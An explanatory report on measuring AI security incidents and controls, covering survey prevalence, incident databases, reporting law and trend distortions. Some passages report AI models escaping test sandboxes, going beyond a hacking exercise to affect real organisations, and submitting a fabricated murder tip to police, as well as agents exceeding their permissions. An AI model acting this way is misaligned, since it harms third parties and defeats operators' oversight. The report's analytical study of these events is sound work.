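# Evidence on how security controls reduce incidents and response costs for AI systems

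## What counts as an AI security incident, a control and a cost

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the data and software connected to them, from break-ins and misuse, and of keeping the systems within the limits their operators set. Organisations do this with security controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit incidents. Some are decades old, such as a second check at login. Others exist only because of AI, such as filters that scan a chatbot's input for hidden instructions. No company can afford all of them. A manager with a fixed budget may have to choose between a monitoring service and a project to restrict what the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) can access. The choice depends on how many incidents each option would prevent and how much it would reduce spending on those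 that still happen.

Published figures are rarely enough to make that choice, partly because the people who compile them count different things. If one company logs every blocked break-in as an incident and another logs only data thefts, the first will seem to have had a worse year even if the same things happened to both.

### Incidents, weaknesses and harms

An AI security incident is an event in which someone compromises or misuses an AI system or the data and tools it can reach, or in which the system acts outside its permitted scope. The event must have occurred, but it need not have caused harm.

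A vulnerability, by contrast, is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. It may be an ordinary software flaw, but in an AI system it may also lie in the model. For example, a model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Vulnerabilities have their own registers, such as the AI Vulnerability Database, which catalogues ways that models, datasets and systems can fail.

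An attempted attack is one that the defender stops. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. These count as attempts, while the theft Binance suffered in October counts as an incident. The two should be tallied separately because a combined total of 58 would not measure the number of attempts or the number of incidents.

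Near misses are harder to classify. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a search of the company's internal test records for cases where models escaped the sandbox, the walled-off environment in which the tests run. The search found that models had used faulty sandbox settings, but that this had not compromised any outside system. Whether to log such a case as a near miss or a minor incident depends on whether the model had permission to do what it did, which operators do not always specify.

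Harm is the consequence of an incident. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues define it as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests" in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of 499 publicly reported incidents. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they coded the worst case they could imagine. This rule is defensible for mapping risks, but it would inflate an estimate of losses.

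Reports on AI security often mix four things that call for different controls. One is an attack on an AI system, such as prompt injection or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another is an attack made with AI, in which the intruder uses AI to write a convincing lure or find a flaw. The victim of such an attack may not own an AI system, and if they have a chatbot, its built-in defences don't protect against the attack.

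In some incidents, an AI agent acts outside its assigned scope with no attacker present. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data-security software, reports 188 such cases. None of them would appear in a count of attacks on AI systems, although both counts could be reported as "AI incidents". In a controlled example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, which controls that keep intruders out would not have prevented.

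The last of the four is shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. Using them is an ongoing risk, but an incident occurs only if, say, an employee pastes a confidential contract into an unapproved chatbot. Leaks of this sort may build up over months with no single moment when something went wrong, and public databases record such leaks poorly. Li and colleagues point out that the two databases they used define an incident as a single event, so cumulative harms are unlikely to appear in them.

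### Three cases from 2026

Those public databases use their own definitions, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) compare in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights, including privacy. The AI Incident Database, a public archive supplied by volunteers, uses a looser definition that accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC, a similar archive of AI incidents and controversies, requires a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. None of the definitions is specific to security. Agarwal and Nene found entries in AIAAIC that would not meet the OECD's definition, including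 a report that scientific journals had published papers with AI-written introductions.

Three events from the second half of 2026 show how much turns on the wording.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, describing a sighting it had made up. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). No one had attacked the model or asked it to lie to the police. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the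 two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

The tip is a security incident because an AI agent acted outside its permitted scope, though it did almost no harm. Anthropic's instructions forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, so the model arguably kept to the letter of them. It is more sensible to read scope as including what the operator plainly intended, since otherwise any gap in the instructions would turn a failure into permitted behaviour. Anthropic did not treat the submission as permitted either. Its October review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), includes a category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites "when it should not have", and rates the real-world impact of the cases it covers as minimal. The tip fits the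 AI Incident Database as a near harm. It probably does not meet the OECD's definition, and AIAAIC could not have listed it before October because nobody outside Anthropic knew of it until then.

The Binance theft involved an attacker from the start. In June, a member of the team that develops the exchange's wallets (the software that stores and trades cryptocurrency) downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the device and changed the credentials, but the intruders had learned who worked on the team. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after a sham interview that included a video meeting with the head of a fictitious company. On 20 October, the attacker used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. The theft, worth $6.3 billion,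 followed nine days later. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the charge.

The intruder misused the victim's own AI system, so this is an AI security incident. It is also an attack made with AI, although most of the steps, including a tampered download, a fake job offer and stolen credentials, did not need AI. Counting the whole $6.3 billion as "losses from AI" would attribute all of it to the AI tool and ignore those other steps. It is also unclear which control failed. The tool needs better defences if the attacker tricked it into exceeding its instructions, or fewer powers if the attacker used those it already had.

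In October the security start-up Cathedral used its own AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026), a Peruvian news report that draws on The Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. It also said its monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

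The intrusion is a poor fit for the term "AI security incident" because it was a break-in to business software, even though the victim is an AI company and the intruder used AI agents. A workable limit is to count an event only if the organisation's own AI system was its target, route or source, and on the published accounts Anthropic's was none of these. Without that limit, the clause about data that an AI system "can reach" would cover almost any breach at a company that connects AI assistants to its internal messages, as many now do. The case could still be included in the AI Incident Database, since an AI system is plainly implicated, and it arguably meets the OECD's definition, because the use of an AI system exposed private details about staff.

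| Case | AI security incident? | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | Yes, if scope includes what the operator intended | Probably not: no clear harm | Yes, as a near harm | Doubtful: public since October, but hardly a loss or crisis |
| Binance theft | Yes: misuse of the victim's AI tool | Yes, if the tool's part in the theft counts as a cause | Yes | Yes |
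| Cathedral intrusion | No, unless any data within an AI system's reach is enough | Arguably, for staff privacy | Yes | Arguably |

### What controls do

Security specialists sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an incident before it happens. For example, Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, to detect models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags such an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, so it also helps with detection.

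Detective controls reveal incidents that are under way or already finished. One example is the automated monitors that Anthropic ran on its test transcripts. Such a monitor could not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, but running it early might have shortened the 72 days before anyone noticed.

Corrective controls limit the damage and reduce the chance of a repeat. After the false tip and similar cases, Anthropic said that it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the credentials of the engineers involved. During the theft, the exchange had to build new procedures for revoking the attacker's authorisations. This slowed its response, and the last unauthorised transfer went out nearly four hours after the first.

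Whether a control is preventive or detective affects how to measure its success. An effective preventive control should reduce the number of incidents, while an effective detective control will often increase the number recorded because it finds events that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A company may therefore have become safer even if it reports twice as many incidents after buying better monitoring.

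### Counts, prevalence and rates

The count is the number of incidents. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for incidents to occur, measured in systems deployed, tasks run or users served. The incident rate is the count divided by exposure. Prevalence is the share of organisations that had at least one incident in a given period.

Suppose ten companies use AI agents for a year, and the agents carry out three million tasks in total. Seven companies have no incidents, two have one each and one has four. The count is six, the prevalence (the share of companies with at least one incident) is 30 per cent, and the incident rate is two per million tasks. The next year the agents carry out six million tasks, and five of the companies have nine incidents in total. The count has risen by half and prevalence has risen to 50 per cent, but the rate has fallen to 1.5 per million. It would be true to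 say both that incidents have risen sharply and that each task has become safer. Many vendor surveys call prevalence the "incident rate", which hides this difference.

With real data, the unit must also be chosen. In AISI's exercise, 9 of 43 runs (about 21 per cent) included unsanctioned actions, yet the published reports treat the whole episode as one incident. The choice of exposure can matter even more. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access to outside systems in about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed that Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. The rate fell from one incident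 per 47,000 transcripts in the first search to one per 120 million in the wider one, some 2,500 times lower for nearly the same set of events. The wider search took in many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and its first stage found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts. Including transcripts in which an incident could hardly have happened lowers the rate and makes any system look safer.

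### Response cost and total loss

Response cost is what an organisation spends to detect, investigate, contain, report and repair an incident. Total loss also includes what was stolen, lost business and harm to other people. In Philadelphia, nearly the whole cost was for the response, which included Anthropic's review of its records, its notices to the agencies involved and the time police staff spent tracing the tip. At Binance, the stolen assets were worth far more than any plausible bill for investigators and new systems. The exchange froze about $2.85 billion of assets and said it was repaying every customer whose funds the thieves took, which moved the customers' loss onto its own books. If a company does not promise to compensate outsiders, and no law or contract requires it to, the harm to them may never appear in its accounts.

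A control can raise the response cost while lowering the total loss. Having investigators work through the night raises the response cost, but may cut the total loss by far more if they stop a theft an hour sooner. Neither figure includes the price of the control itself, so a buyer has to subtract it separately.

If the six first-year incidents at the ten companies in the earlier example each cost $50,000 in response, the total is $300,000. A control that costs $100,000 a year and halves the incident rate would avoid three incidents and save $150,000, a net gain of $50,000. If each incident also causes $200,000 of lost business and harm to others, the same control avoids $750,000 of total loss, and the net gain is $650,000.

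## How often AI security incidents are reported

Nobody keeps a complete count of AI security incidents. Most figures come from surveys that security companies pay for. In 2026, the share of organisations reporting an incident ranged from about one in five to nearly nine in ten, depending on the survey. All of these surveys measure how many organisations had an incident, not how often incidents occurred.

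### The 2026 surveys side by side

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which draws on the company's yearly study of data breaches, gives the lowest figure. Teleport (2026), which sells access-control software for computer infrastructure, hired a market research firm to interview security leaders. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) prepared its survey for the security vendor Cequence, according to TechInformed.

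Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents, published one survey earlier in the year. A second survey followed in November, and DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) reports its results. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) has the highest figures. AvePoint sells data-governance software and commissioned the work from Osterman Research.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
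|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | An attack on AI models or applications | About 20% |
| Gravitee, November, in DIGIT | 900 senior technology leaders, UK and US | An agent-related security or privacy incident in the past 12 months | 52% |
| Teleport | 205 security and infrastructure leaders, firms with 500 or more staff | An AI-related incident, experienced or strongly suspected | 59% |
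| EMA, in TechInformed | 202 IT and security decision-makers, firms with 1,000 or more staff | An agent acting outside its scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% |
| Gravitee, earlier survey | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents | An agent-related incident in the past 12 months, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| AvePoint, AI agents | 750 managers and executives in finance, healthcare and government | Any of seven kinds of "breach" in the past 12 months | 88.4% |
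| AvePoint, generative AI | The same 750 | Any of eight kinds of "breach" in the past 12 months | 89.5% |

The definition of an incident can double the reported rate. EMA's 65 per cent combines the 29 per cent of respondents who reported an out-of-scope action with a measurable effect on the organisation, such as exposed data or a financial loss, and the 36 per cent who reported a near miss that someone caught before it had a material impact. The combined figure counts any action outside an agent's permitted scope as an incident, whether or not it caused harm. The OECD's definition requires harm, so the rate under it would be closer to 29 per cent.

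Survey results also depend on whether suspected incidents are counted. In Gravitee's earlier survey, 88 per cent of firms had "experienced or suspected" an incident. In November, 52 per cent had experienced one, and DIGIT does not mention suspected cases. Incidents probably did not fall that far, because the share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7 to 16 per cent between April and November. The change of wording probably explains much of the 36-point drop, though the respondents changed too. Teleport's figure also includes firms that only "strongly suspect" an incident, and its announcement sets no limit on how long ago the incident happened.

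In the November results, 58 per cent of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52 per cent had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. The two figures are compatible only if the 58 per cent covers a longer period, other kinds of incident or a smaller group of respondents.

AvePoint used the broadest definition. Its list of generative AI breaches includes an assistant producing inaccurate content, a coding tool writing insecure code, and the discovery that staff were using unapproved AI tools. Its list for agents includes logging too poor to support an investigation. Most security teams would call these faults, weaknesses or risks rather than breaches, and with a definition this broad it is unsurprising that only one organisation in ten reported none. The figures for narrower items are much lower, at 50.1 per cent for data that agents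 exposed or retained improperly and 49.6 per cent for agents manipulated by malicious or untrusted inputs. AvePoint's chart does not make clear whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those with a breach. If they cover only those with a breach, about 44 per cent of all respondents had a data exposure.

People can also disagree about whether an event was an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), published in April, reports a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells AI security software. Agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53 per cent of organisations, but only 47 per cent reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Some respondents whose agents had exceeded their permissions must either not have counted this as a security incident or have been recalling an older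 case. Five days later the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced another survey, in which 65 per cent reported agent-related incidents in a one-year period.

### Who answered, and what they could know

IBM's figure is low partly because it measures something different. Every organisation in the study had already suffered a data breach, so one in five is the share of breached organisations that reported an attack on their AI. If one organisation in ten suffers such a breach in a year, IBM's fraction would mean that about 2 per cent of all organisations had an AI-related breach. Attacks on AI systems that never became data breaches would add to that share.

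The other surveys over-represent organisations with more opportunity for incidents. EMA's respondents, for example, all worked at large firms that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Larger businesses are also considerably more likely to report ordinary breaches. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 42 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees reported a breach or attack in the past year, against 69 per cent of those with 250 or more.

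The mix of industries matters less. In Gravitee's November survey, 66 per cent of financial firms and 63 per cent of healthcare organisations had an incident, compared with an average of 52 per cent. AvePoint drew about a third of its respondents from each of these two industries and the rest from government. If government bodies matched Gravitee's average, about 60 per cent of a sample with AvePoint's mix would have had an incident. Even if every government body had had one, the figure would be only 76 per cent.

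Chance explains little of the spread. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about seven points either way for Teleport's 59 per cent, based on 205 respondents, and about two points for AvePoint's figure, based on 750. Differences in wording and company size are large enough that a single underlying prevalence could produce most of the range in the table. The surveys therefore cannot show whether Gravitee's respondents had safer systems than AvePoint's.

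Respondents may also be unaware of incidents. In EMA's survey, 46 per cent could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the past 30 days. Just over a third reported no known out-of-scope action, but some of them may have missed one. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, adds that seven of the 202 organisations most often learned of such behaviour from a customer or partner. Nobody has measured whether loose wording raises the published figures more than poor records lower them.

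### What the UK's official survey measures

DSIT's survey has a much stronger design than any of the vendors' surveys. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses and weighted the answers to represent businesses of all sizes and sectors, apart from sole traders and firms with no IT or online presence. About 43 per cent had identified a cyber security breach or attack in the previous 12 months.

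The share of British businesses that suffered a cyber incident also depends largely on what counts as an incident. Of the 43 per cent that had a breach or attack, most had received phishing messages, which try to trick staff into giving away passwords or money, and 51 per cent had experienced nothing else. Without that phishing-only group, the share falls to about 21 per cent. The share that fell victim to a cyber crime was 19 per cent, or 3 per cent excluding phishing crimes.

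None of these figures measures AI incidents. DSIT added questions on AI to this edition, but its outline of the survey lists them under security practices, separate from the questions on breaches. If thieves took customer records through a company's chatbot, the company would presumably be counted in the 43 per cent without the breach being recorded as an AI incident.

The AI questions show that few businesses have prepared for AI's risks. About 31 per cent were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24 per cent of those, or about 7 per cent of all businesses, had security practices or processes to manage its risks. The 24 per cent figure makes businesses look somewhat less prepared than they are, since those only considering AI may have nothing to protect yet.

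The survey is also a useful check on claims about "UK firms". *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a figure from the software company ServiceNow that is about twice the official figure for breaches of every kind. If fewer than a third of businesses were using or considering AI in late 2025, 88 per cent could hardly have had an incident with AI agents by October 2026. The ServiceNow figure must describe a selected group, probably larger companies that already run agents.

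### News databases and insurance claims

Public databases count events rather than organisations, and they depend on press coverage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as collections of news reports that capture only a fraction of AI harms.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two with the AIAAIC archive and merged the duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor. The total covers AI harms of every kind, from chatbot errors to car crashes. In Gravitee's survey alone, 52 per cent of 900 firms, or roughly 470, had an agent-related incident within one year. Even if many of those were trivial, very few incidents inside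 companies seem to reach a database.

A single database entry can also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few entries described groups of cases.

Other entries contain no specific event. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is a monitor entry based on news of an industry report that 32 per cent of organisations had suffered breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to the monitor's explanation, the article describes no specific AI incident. Someone who counts entries without reading them will therefore mix vendor surveys with records of events. For this reason,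 Allmendinger and colleagues checked every record from the monitor to see whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed.

Insurers can calculate a rate more easily because they know how many policies they have sold and how many led to a claim. But victims claim only if they are insured, know they are, and have lost enough to make claiming worthwhile. In the UK survey, 47 per cent of businesses had some cyber insurance, usually as part of a wider policy, and only 10 per cent had a dedicated policy. Another 22 per cent did not know whether they were insured. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, so most breaches would never appear in an insurer's records.

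### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent and narrow. Mengesha and colleagues describe the law as of May 2026. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 covers companies that provide general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but businesses that use the models have no such duty. No authority has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that would commonly be considered serious.

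The American state laws cover even fewer companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do the same from 2027. Both laws require reports only of catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the developer or the state to tell the public. In May 2026, no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents as such.

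Most events in the vendor surveys would fall outside all of these laws. If a retailer's agent deletes a customer database, the state laws do not apply, because the retailer does not develop frontier models. Article 73 would apply only if the agent counted as a high-risk system and the deletion as a serious incident. The state laws would not cover the Binance theft either, despite its size, because Binance is not a frontier developer. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is less clear, since Anthropic is a frontier developer and its model did something nobody had intended, but one invented sighting is far less serious than the disasters these laws are meant to address.

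### Company filings and developers' own reports

US securities law creates a different kind of public record, because companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and may be liable for misstatements. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published the first comparison of these filings with known AI incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had ever mentioned that type of risk.

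In half of the incidents (950), the company never mentioned the risk. In 845 it mentioned the risk both before and after the incident, and in 99 only afterwards. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

The test was lenient because a general warning about the company's AI could count as a mention. Almost half of the valid matches were based on such a warning. For instance, Meta's annual filing of January 2026 listed "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as something that might happen. Investors can learn from such a filing that a company is aware of a danger, but not how often it has led to an incident.

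Companies' filings cover security risks more often than most other AI risks. They left out the risk type for 30 to 42 per cent of incidents involving security vulnerabilities, cyberattacks and a few similar categories, compared with 95 per cent or more of those involving disinformation or damage to the information ecosystem. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to what investors care about, since an attack on a company's own system costs it money, whereas harm to society at large often does not. Across all types of risk, the share of incidents whose risk type was missing from the filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. This is because companies now warn about more of the risks, but they still seldom acknowledge particular incidents.

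The filings also leave out most of the organisations that buy security controls. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. Among the matched incidents, companies had mentioned the risk beforehand in 58 per cent of cases where they supplied the AI system, but in only 24 per cent where they deployed one without supplying it. But most companies in the vendor surveys use AI without making it.

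AI developers sometimes publish incidents themselves. Anthropic's reports on its transcript searches are unusual in giving enough detail to calculate an incident rate, but Anthropic decided which records to search and which findings were serious. A developer that searched less thoroughly would find fewer incidents to publish, so ranking developers by published incidents could make the least careful one look the safest.

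## How changing use and reporting distort incident trends

Reported AI incidents can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because people use them more, or because record-keeping has improved. A company that wants to know whether its security controls work has to tell these explanations apart, which it can't do from most published trends.

### What makes a count rise

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

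recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × probability of recording

The probability of recording is the chance that an incident ends up in the log, survey or database used to count incidents. Preventive controls aim to reduce incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure and recording can change for reasons unrelated to security, such as a drop in the price of AI services or a new reporting law.

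Suppose a group of firms has 1,000 AI deployments and 500 incidents in year one, and records 20 per cent of the incidents. In year two it has 2,000 deployments and 600 incidents, and records 30 per cent of the incidents.

| | Year one | Year two | Year two ÷ year one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| True incidents per deployment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of incidents recorded | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
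| Recorded incidents | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |

Records have risen by 80 per cent, although the true incident rate has fallen by 40 per cent. An analyst who knew the number of deployments but not the share of incidents recorded would divide records by deployments and find a fall from 0.10 to 0.09, an improvement of only 10 per cent. If the firms had recorded 40 per cent of incidents in year two, the same calculation would have shown the rate rising to 0.12.

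This distortion is greatest for controls that improve detection. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and notices 30 of them. It buys a monitoring system that stops some attacks early and reveals most of the others, so that true incidents fall to 60 and the detection rate rises to 80 per cent. The log now contains 48 incidents, a rise of 60 per cent, although true incidents have fallen by 40 per cent. The logged count would have stayed at 30 if the detection rate had risen only to 50 per cent. If the company cancelled the system because of the higher count, logged incidents would probably fall while true incidents rose.

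### How an event gets into a public database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that determine how likely a public database is to record an incident. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

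Losses compound across the six steps. If 70 per cent of the events reaching each step passed it, about 12 per cent of all events would reach the database. At 80 per cent, the figure would be 26 per cent. A modest improvement at every step could therefore more than double the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

Some incidents are far more likely to be reported than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot may spread online within hours and draw a public statement from the company. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes, the bank may eventually replace it without anyone identifying the problem. Security incidents inside companies also tend to go unreported, since outsiders seldom see them and the company wants to protect its reputation.

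The way each database gathers material can also create a trend. The OECD's monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so when newspapers return to a story weeks later, the monitor may count it as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named volunteers had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84 per cent. If a few of the most active volunteers stopped submitting, the count could fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

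### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work around these problems with public data. The analyst first writes a "monitoring question" with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. A security team might ask, "Among AI agents with access to customer records, how many send a record to an unauthorised recipient per quarter?" Fixing the wording in advance keeps the definition of an incident the same from one period to the next.

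The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements, such as those from compulsory crash reports, are best. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the two trends together place the question in one of four categories.

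| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The question is "unclassifiable" if either trend is flat or too uncertain. The labels describe only direction, so total harm can grow even when the label is "mitigating", as it did in the main case study, on chatbots and self-harm.

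The researchers asked how many conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The minimum count in the AI Incident Database rose from two such conversations in 2024 to 10,014 in 2025 because some entries covered groups of cases.

For a better estimate, they used OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to their estimates of all weekly US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. That gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's published tests, they inferred that about 60 per cent of ChatGPT's replies were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent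 from October.

On these figures, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million but fell from 60 per cent to about a third of relevant conversations. To allow for error, the researchers reran the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, assuming the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. This gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to "mitigating", 31.6 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "escalating".

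The finding depends heavily on one company's tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of unsatisfactory replies, so errors in the number of users largely cancel out of the rate. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from OpenAI's newer models scoring better on a set of challenging conversations. Ordinary conversations may have gone better than those tests imply, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same time.

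The evidence is firmer for self-driving cars, because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. Reported incidents nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The weight for "mitigating" was 91 per cent for these data.

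The method works much less well for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms, but left the question unclassified. In Verizon's annual breach data, confirmed breaches at financial organisations with 1,000 or more staff fell from 117 to 50, while those in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers think the fall among large firms probably reflects noise and changes in who supplied Verizon with data. They also could not estimate exposure, because that would require counting failed attacks, which attackers do not declare and victims seldom report.

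Data on most AI security incidents that involve an attacker have the same gap. Cases in which an agent exceeds its permissions without an attacker are easier to track, because the operator can at least count the tasks the agent ran.

### Correcting for delay and publicity

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) track AI incidents with methods that health agencies use to follow epidemics through late and incomplete reports. They first estimate how long incidents take to enter the records and use this to fill in the counts for recent months, for which reports are still arriving. They then adjust for exposure and, where publicity seems to affect the count, for public attention. A statistical model sorts the adjusted series into phases ranging from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

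Reporting delays can greatly distort recent trends. In the AI Incident Database, reports of self-driving car incidents arrived an average of 170 days after the event, so a chart of the latest few months would show a decline that might disappear as more reports arrived. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio made with AI), the median delay since 2021 was one day.

California's collision reports can help test whether such corrections are enough. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days, so the record does not depend on press coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the official reports reached 22.

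The news-based series and the series of actual self-driving car collisions barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, and shifting the dates by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.20. The phases that the researchers derived from the two sources matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. A company that used the news-based series to judge the cars' safety would have learned almost nothing about the pattern of collisions.

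Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles declined slightly. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is only slight evidence that the cars became safer.

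There is no official record of deepfakes to check the trend against. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but in the series adjusted for exposure, the lasting increase began in March 2022. That date held up when the researchers varied their settings, but it depends on their measure of exposure, which was the number of "stars" (a kind of public bookmark) that eight deepfake projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars reflect developers' interest in a tool, which may be only weakly related to how many fakes people make with it.

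The correction for publicity, based on Google searches for "deepfake", could also remove part of a real increase in fraud, because a wave of fraud may itself lead more people to search for the word.

Abraham and colleagues also used the adjusted series to evaluate controls. They report that risk fell significantly after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, whereas later international agreements and laws had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Few deepfake incidents were recorded in 2020, so a handful of missing reports could have produced the same fall.

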